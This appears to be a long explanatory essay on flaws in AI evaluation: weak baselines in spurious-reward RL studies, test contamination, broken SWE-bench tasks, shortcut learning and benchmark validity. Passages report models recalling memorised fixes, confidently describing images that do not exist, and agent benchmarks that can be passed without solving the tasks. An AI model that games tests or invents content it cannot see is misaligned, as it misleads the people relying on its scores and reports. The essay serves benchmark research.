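Part of the surprise came from a weak baseline. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of them reported a score before training that was well below what others had measured for the same model. *Spurious Rewards* reported 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, whereas a standardised evaluation had found 64.3%. Even after training, some models in the seven papers scored below their properly measured baselines.

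The likely causes were unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures and answer-length limits, and scoring programs that failed to recognise correct answers in unexpected formats. Training may then have taught the model to cope with the test's format, which a better prompt could also have achieved. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied Shao and colleagues' paper, gives evidence of this. It describes a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training.

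If the model really started at 64.3%, random rewards added about 6.5 points instead of 21.4. But this calculation compares scores from two different evaluations. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores by the same 15 points, which would leave the gains intact. The post's authors agreed that it would be ideal to retest every model in the same way, but said that as far as they knew the trained models were not available. The commenter concluded that the post showed the papers had too little evidence, not that they were wrong.

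Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, made a more direct comparison by repeating the training. They found that Qwen's official chat template, a standard format for questions, sharply lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent gain only restored what the model could do without the template. The comparison between correct and random rewards is more reliable because Shao and colleagues tested both trained models in the same way, so an error in the starting score doesn't affect the 7.7-point difference.

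### Why random rewards might help

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its answers and then made up the output, because it could not run the code. Before training, it did this on 65% of problems and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59%, which would account for roughly half of the reported gain.

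They tested the idea by changing how the model used Python. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without training, but the same opening lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. When they rewarded responses with boxed answers only if the responses contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. The gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained under the same restriction, so code cannot be the only habit involved.

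Shao and colleagues favour **clipping** as the explanation for how coin-toss rewards could strengthen a habit. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of a word, typically to 20% of its current value in either direction. A word with a probability of 10% can therefore rise only to 12%. For a word at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so it never restricts a rise. Random updates in both directions would then leave a small net drift towards whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) saw such a drift in a toy problem with two equally good options. GRPO shifted probability towards the option that was more likely at the start, while an older, simpler procedure did not.

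Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, and random rewards did not reliably help in any of them. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in February 2026 they revised their abstract to give clipping as the explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same ablation on the same model and got the opposite result. Scores often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words or word pieces, and calculated that its contribution to the training signal was at most about a seventeenth of the rest.

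Chance may explain much of this disagreement. Shao and colleagues had noted that their runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, with some improving and others getting worse. The two teams also used different software and prompts. Chen and colleagues saw repeated gains without clipping, which is good evidence that clipping is not the whole explanation, but it is less clear whether clipping contributes.

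Another explanation is **contamination**, where random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Neither model could do this for any problem published after both models were released. They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that training with random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

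The first experiment is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the test. The second is weaker evidence that this caused the gain, because the arithmetic problems were not only new but also different in kind from MATH-500. They were long calculations with answers to many decimal places, which leave little room for a change of approach. Shao and colleagues' results on a newer competition fit the contamination account better. On problems from 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On problems from 2025, which the model could not have seen, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

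Chen and colleagues argue instead that **prior skill** decides who benefits. If a model gets c of its G responses right, random rewards lose on average

c(G − c) / G

of the credit that correct rewards would have given to the right responses. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so stronger models should suffer less. In their experiments, random rewards improved a strong Llama model that had learned from another model's reasoning, but not a weaker Qwen model.

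The formula isn't enough to answer the question, because it gives the same 1.75 for a model that gets only 2 of 16 right, and a smaller loss doesn't explain a gain. When the model is strong, most rewarded responses are correct, but this doesn't explain the gain either since, as Shao and colleagues point out, most penalised responses are correct too. The strong Llama model is also a poor test for ruling out contamination, because both the model it was built from and its teacher model showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

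*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate a model's skill from the responses it produces. The experiment used two versions of one OLMo model, saved shortly before and shortly after it began training on more specialised material. Each version wrote a set of responses to newly generated school-type problems. Both versions then trained on each set 16 times, with identical random rewards.

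| Responses written by | Version trained | Starting score | Average change in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same responses and rewards. The number of right answers rewarded by chance cannot explain this difference, so something about the model being trained also matters. Since the problems were new, memorised test answers cannot fully explain the gains.

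In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random words or word pieces. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The model could therefore improve without seeing a real problem, as long as the prompt indicated the kind of task. This fits the idea that random rewards sometimes strengthen an approach the model already has.

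The best runs make the effect look far more dependable than it is. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 on average. The last row is more convincing, because its other 15 runs still gained almost 12 points on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the correct answers to the test, which random rewards are supposed to exclude.

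Random rewards don't always help Qwen models either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of Qwen2.5-7B in which reversing the rewards on 40% of problems barely reduced the final score, while reversing them on half stopped learning. They reviewed 58 studies and consider the cause of the gains an open question. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links this and other surprising results to how well a model already suits the task, which is compatible with several of the explanations.

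The explanations may also interact, which would make single ablations hard to interpret. In the account by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. If so, removing either clipping or contamination would remove the gain, and each would look like the whole cause. But if code, a better answer format and memorisation can each raise the score alone, removing one may change little. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to train with and without clipping, on both old and new problems, with enough seeds that the result would not depend on one lucky run.

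## Test material that leaks into training

Random rewards seemed to work partly because the model may already have been trained on test material. Leakage occurs when a model's score is inflated by information that is available during development but would be missing in real use. Contamination is a form of leakage in which the training data include test questions or answers. Repeating the test with more seeds averages out luck but doesn't remove this inflation, because it affects every run.

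### How leakage happens

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sorted the cases of leakage they found in scientific papers into eight types. The blood pressure, tissue and autism examples below come from published studies.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test the model on the data it trained on |
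| Preprocessing all the data together | They copy rare cases to balance the data, then split it, so copies land on both sides |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | They keep the inputs that best predict the outcome, counting the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same record is in the training data and the test data |
| Inputs that encode the answer | A model predicts high blood pressure from, among other things, whether the patient takes drugs for it |
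| Test data from before the training period | A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 "predicts" events of 2012 |
| Related cases on both sides | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets, but the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test data | An autism study leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Kapoor and Narayanan include the last type because it inflates scores in the same way as the others. Strictly, it isn't leakage, because no test information reaches the model.

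Test material also leaks into language models' training data because developers collect text from across the web, including published benchmarks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three sources of leakage: web pages that quote test questions, artificial training problems based on those questions, and public datasets that include the test portion.

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The latest count in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields. This count adds up reviews by people who went looking for mistakes, so it isn't an error rate. The reviews' results vary widely. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the total is far too low. They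 write in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that, in many fields, researchers who systematically look for leakage find it in most of the studies they sample.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested how leakage had affected research on predicting civil war, where several political scientists had reported near-perfect results from complex machine learning models. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method. Those four, all from leading journals, were the only ones in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors.

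Three of the four mishandled missing data. Researchers often fill a gap in a table, such as a country's unknown income, with an estimate based on the other entries. Estimates based on the whole table can contain information about the test outcomes. One paper filled the gaps in the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused a dataset with filled gaps. The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

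With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model rates a random case of war as riskier than a random case of peace, so guessing gives 0.5.) The leaks had helped logistic regression too, but the complex models could make more use of them, so a comparison can be unfair even when all the models use the same leaked data.

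These errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have caught them by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data, why each input is legitimate and whom the test data represent. They say answering the questions would have exposed all four errors, although they checked this on papers whose errors they already knew. A reviewer still can't verify the answers without the code.

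### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request from one of 12 public Python projects with the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own fix and passes if the new code satisfies hidden tests from the project's original fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Model developers then routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models.

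By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

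- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details that the task never mentions. One task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A working solution that uses any other name fails.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for features that the task never mentions. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, while its tests covered two other problems that the developers had fixed at the same time.
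- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model found them difficult. About 82 tasks are affected, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the research group's earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, barely above the record.

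Some models did have information that the tasks left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the reference fix or exact details for some tasks. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini needed only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model could reproduce details from. GPT-5 had the reference fixes, so its questions could have given hints, though a second model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

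Faulty tests and memorisation make each other worse. Remembering the fix helps a model pass a sound test only if it could not have solved the task itself. But if a test requires something the task doesn't state, even a skilled model may fail unless it remembers the missing detail. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 90% of the 418 other tasks, or 376. One fails all 82 flawed tasks, while the other remembers enough to pass 31 of them. They score 75.2% and 81.4%, and the six-point gap comes entirely from memorisation. As models get better at the sound tasks, more of the remaining gap between them comes from the flawed ones.

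Training on Django's release notes is not cheating in itself. A programmer who had read them would have the same advantage, and Django users benefit from a model that handles Django well. But the score then poorly predicts how the model will do on a company's private code.

The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) found that the maintainers of these projects would reject roughly half of the passing fixes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not treat this as a limit on what the agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

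### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that Scale AI had built this harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents investigated these tasks, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the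 tasks are broken. The true share may be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The best score, 80.3%, is too high to come from sound tasks alone. It means 587 passes, but even with the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 tasks are sound, so at least 56 passes must have been on broken ones. Weak tests could account for many of these, since the engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Memorization may account for others, though OpenAI found much less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified when it probed models earlier in the year, and no model could recite a complete fix. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI has not published its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't recalculate scores on the sound tasks alone.

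### Did the model see the test?

The most direct check is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. The K2-Horizon team removed every training document that shared a run of eight words or word pieces with the test material. These documents made up at most 0.026% of any data source. The team acknowledges that this search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test question but different wording. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard method would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches. They also found exact copies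 of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had missed these copies and have since removed them.

The MBPP figure needs careful interpretation because its definition of a match is broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might teach. Whether a similar exercise in the training data counts as contamination depends on what is being claimed about the model. The overlap hardly matters to someone who wants simple Python functions, but it undermines the claim that the model can solve unfamiliar problems.

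Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so they test the model's memory. Wu and colleagues did this on MATH-500 with a completion test, which gives the model the start of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. The test needs a control, because some endings are easy to guess. The 2025 AIME problems were too new for Qwen2.5-Math-7B or a Llama model to have seen, but given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen completed 17% of them exactly and Llama 10%. Given only the first 60%, neither model completed any of them, but Qwen still completed 20% of the 2024 problems, which were public before its release. Failing the test is only weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a problem, since it can remember an answer without remembering the question's wording.

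Researchers can also look for copying in what a model writes. *E2E-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models rebuild public software from a specification. On 30 of 186 tasks, more than half of Claude Fable 5's code matched the original in runs of 12 words or symbols. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports no sign of word-for-word copying in a similar comparison on other coding tasks. A model that remembers how a fix works but writes it differently would pass this check.

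Statistical detectors look for subtler traces, such as a model's unusual confidence in the test's exact wording. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of them on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

| How the detector works | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Compares the model's confidence on the test with its confidence on similar unseen text | A difference in style between the two texts can look like memory |
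| Does the same, but generates the comparison text artificially | Most benchmarks are too small to train a good generator |
| Checks whether seeing other questions from the test helps the model predict this one, which it should if the test is new | It gives similar results for the part of a dataset that the model trained on and the part it didn't |

In one set of 32 trials, the last detector reported contamination every time, though only half the trials involved it. The first detector was the most dependable, but it needs unseen text that closely matches the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that further training can also hide the traces of contamination, so that detectors' accuracy falls towards chance while the score stays inflated.

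A detector that finds nothing may simply have had too few questions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate the number it needs as

n ≈ (2.5 / (α × e))²

where α is the share of questions the model has seen and e is the average difference in the detector's readings between seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. This gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If e is 0.5 and a tenth of the questions leaked, the detector needs about 2,500 questions. With the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, it could reliably detect contamination only if at least 22% had leaked. These are rough figures, because the formula proved unreliable in all nine trials where Shihab and colleagues tested the small samples it recommended.

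### Keeping the test out

Benchmark makers can add a canary string, a unique random sequence, to their files so that developers can identify them and leave them out of the training data. This works only if developers filter for the string and everyone who copies the questions copies the string too. It would have done little for SWE-bench, because the fixes were already in the public projects the benchmark was built from.

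Keeping the questions private gives stronger protection. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 new coding tasks, 24 public and 76 private. To guard against faulty tests, the benchmark requires that on every task the reference fix scores full marks, and that both the untouched code and a change that does nothing score zero. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy or deliberately deceptive fixes that the scoring program must classify correctly.

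But outsiders can't check private tasks for flaws. Ganhotra makes this complaint about scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor publish from their internal tests. Private tasks also don't stay entirely private, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there.

### How much of the score depends on it

A model may have seen a question without benefiting from it. In the simplest case,

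inflation = c × (accuracy on seen questions − accuracy the model would have had on them unseen)

where c is the share of questions it saw. If the arithmetic model has seen half of its test problems and does 4 points better on those, its score rises by 2 points. The rise is the same if it has seen only a twentieth of them but does 40 points better. A detector, at best, finds c.

A model may score lower on new questions than on old ones because it memorized the old ones, because the new ones are harder, or both. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 similar tasks that were newer than the model. These two figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap is due to memory.

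Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, got closer by disguising the old tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions throughout each project, and reordered and rewrote some of the code around the bug. They checked that the disguised code still ran correctly and had the same bug.

| Model | Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
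| GPT-5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | The 300 with the strongest signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Changing only the names lowered scores by 6 to 7.4 points, while rewording the reports lowered them by at most 2. In a separate test, the researchers found signs that each model remembered more than 65% of the tasks, so most of what the models had seen did not affect whether they passed.

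The newer tasks are the control, and they suggest that the disguise does not itself make a task harder. But GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of them, so a drop proportional to the one on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The step counts are better evidence, because the disguise made the model take 76% more steps on the old tasks and only 8% more on the new ones. Even so, part of what the model lost may have been general familiarity with famous projects, which is useful in real work, rather than memory of particular fixes.

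Testing a model on rewritten questions can also fail to detect leakage. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 coding questions, each with four options and an arbitrary right answer that nobody could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the questions, and compared how the copies did on the same question. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the questions barely reduced the gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), and changing their structure left a smaller but still clear gain (2.8 to 5.6 points). A model that does equally well on a rewritten test may therefore still be relying on leaked answers. The sizes of these gains don't carry over to real benchmarks, where models can also reason their way to an answer.

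The size of the effect also depends on how many times the test material appears in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Their scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The simple formula fails if leaked questions also help with the others. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Accuracy did not rise on a related test, but that test is a poor control because Olmo was close to guessing on it. Accuracy on the unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when only 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate the researchers estimated for real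 training data. The experiment measures what leakage at that rate could do to Olmo's MuSR score. It doesn't show that leakage had already raised the score, because the researchers' search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data.

A developer can go further and retrain the model without the leaked material. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a team that did this to check whether its method of choosing training text worked. The team removed the 0.13% of documents that shared 13 consecutive words with any of 12 benchmarks, then trained a small model from scratch. The method still beat a random choice of text, and the team concluded that contamination could not explain the gain. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a search for 13 matching words misses the paraphrases that Spiesberger and colleagues found. A second training run would also cost far too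 much to be a routine check for the largest models.

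## Right answers for the wrong reasons, and tests of the wrong thing

A model can do well on questions it has never seen and still lack the ability the test is meant to measure. It may be using a shortcut, a feature of the questions that lets it predict the right answer without that ability. Removing leaked questions does not solve this problem, because a shortcut also works on new questions written in the same way.

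### The horse that could not count

In the early 1900s a Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read and name the day of the week for any date. Von Osten charged no admission, and in 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse by comparing questions whose answer the questioner knew with ones whose answer he did not know. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

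| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word among several | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two conditions to rule out fatigue as the cause of the failures. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. Pfungst eventually found that questioners were unknowingly cueing Hans. They leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads very slightly upward when the taps reached the right number.

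The general method is to remove the suspected cue and keep the task, but it fails if some of the cue remains. Von Osten first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse, Hans, had seen around them. Hans got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these tests as ones in which Hans saw nothing, which raises the success rate without sight from 24% to about 53%.

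Von Osten also had a theory that Hans could hear his unspoken questions. When he covered the horse's ears, Hans failed 95% of the time, but he never failed when the coverings were removed or too thin. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, to von Osten's astonishment. Von Osten had blocked the horse's hearing but stayed in view, and his expectations probably produced the results he had predicted.

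The same method can confirm an ability. In 2004, psychologists in Leipzig had a border collie called Rico fetch objects by name from a separate room, where nobody could give him a cue. He brought the right one 37 times out of 40.

### Image questions answered without the image

Machine learning has many cases like Hans. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a text credit printed on many of the horse photographs. Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Because of that result, the Polish benchmark *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) included a test with the question removed.

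Such partial-input tests withhold something the model should need. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each picture question: complete, without the question, without the picture, and with only the answer options. If a model does well with only the options, something about them reveals the answer. If it also needs the question but not the picture, the wording or general knowledge may be enough to answer correctly.

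Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images and videos from six benchmarks and tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

and found averages of 70–80%, with the highest scores on medical benchmarks. The models seldom objected that anything was missing. In a separate test, they confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average.

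The mirage score makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right with the picture and 50% without it has a mirage score of 62.5%, although it is only guessing without the picture. Subtracting the accuracy expected from chance from both figures would correct this. With four options, chance is 25%, so accuracies of 80% with the picture and 60% without it give a mirage score of 75% but a corrected score of 35/55, or about 64%.

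A high score without the pictures shows that the test does not require them, but the model may still use them when it has them. To find out whether it does, a tester could replace a picture with one that has a different correct answer and check whether the model's answer changes.

The most extreme result in *Mirage* came from a small language model that cannot process images. It was trained on the public questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The result shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without seeing the X-rays, but it shows very little about the radiologists' skill, because they had no such training.

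Benchmark makers often look for such questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess, but this may miss some of them. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess than when they asked the same questions as if the image were there. They suggest that telling the model to guess makes it more cautious.

The problem extends beyond medicine. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean benchmark, examines 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the picture. In some, the text contained most of the necessary facts. In others, the model could have eliminated wrong options or worked backwards from the form of the numbers. Some of the 60 correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

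Whether this matters depends on the claim. A doctor who wants the right diagnosis will be glad if a model uses the patient's written history, but a company can't cite the model's score as evidence that it reads X-rays. A benchmark can be built to require the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), accuracy on even the easiest type of question fell by 34 to 61 points when the researchers removed the image.

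### Changing the question

A tester can also change a detail of a question that should not affect the answer. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argued, partly from tests with altered questions, that language models of the time lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks.

A model can pass this kind of test by giving the same answer to everything. The tester therefore also needs small changes that reverse the right answer. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) does this with pairs of similar pieces of code, of which one has a security flaw and the other does not. The net score is

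net score = share of pairs with both answers right − share with both answers wrong

so a model that flags everything, or flags at random, gets zero on average. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both halves of 53% of the pairs and neither half of 27%. Its net score was 0.16, which means that it got both halves right in about 18% of pairs and both wrong in about 2%. On the flawed code alone, it would have scored a respectable 71%. On the harmless code it was right only 45% of the time. The best of the models had a net score of 0.22. These results don't show that the models would miss the same flaws in a complete program, since whether a piece of code is dangerous can depend on code elsewhere.

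If a shortcut comes from the way the whole test was built, changing the existing questions may not remove it. The remedy is to test on material from a new source. The text-only model that beat the radiologists had learned patterns specific to one benchmark, and it would probably fail on X-ray questions written by other people at another hospital.

Testing under new conditions can also expose a wrong theory behind right predictions. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes AI agents that investigate simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In a world with unusual drag, all five completed runs predicted motion well enough to pass, but only one found the correct exponent in the drag law. The reverse happened with gravity: four of five runs found roughly the right exponent, but only one passed the test of long-range prediction. Ten runs are far too few to estimate how often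 either mismatch occurs.

### Scores for doing nothing

The simplest control for an agent benchmark is to score an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

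The cause was a set of deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent recognises that the rules forbid the change and refuses. The empty agent also leaves the ticket unchanged, so it gets the same credit without looking up any rules.

The two agents may have passed different tasks, so their scores don't show that the GPT-4o agent was worse than useless. Suppose doing nothing passes 38 of 100 tasks and another agent passes 50. That agent may have solved as few as 12 of the 62 tasks that require action (19%) or as many as 50 (81%). Its overall score is the same in either case, so the benchmark's makers should report scores for the two groups of tasks separately.

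Zhu and colleagues identify two conditions for a sound score:

ability ⇔ task solved ⇔ positive score

Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the scoring program accept right solutions and reject wrong ones, but SWE-bench's incomplete tests sometimes accept wrong ones. Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. In 2026, an audit from Berkeley also showed that high scores on agent benchmarks were possible without solving the tasks.

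Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist. Under it, benchmark makers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear away leftovers from earlier tasks, and provide a program that solves each task, to show that the task can be solved. If a scoring program searches a response for the right answer, it should also reject responses that list every possible answer. When they applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. They chose prominent benchmarks that anyone could inspect, so their counts may not apply to less prominent ones.

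### What benchmark makers report

A test can be free of shortcuts and still measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers justify inferring an ability from a score. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for words such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper.

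A review of benchmark papers found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of them, all the questions came from whatever data was easily available, and in another 27.0%, some of the questions did. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%.

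That last figure is based on whether each paper made a case for its benchmark, which doesn't determine whether the benchmark is good. The coding also required judgement. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

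| Recommendation | Verdict on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear, but the test should separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
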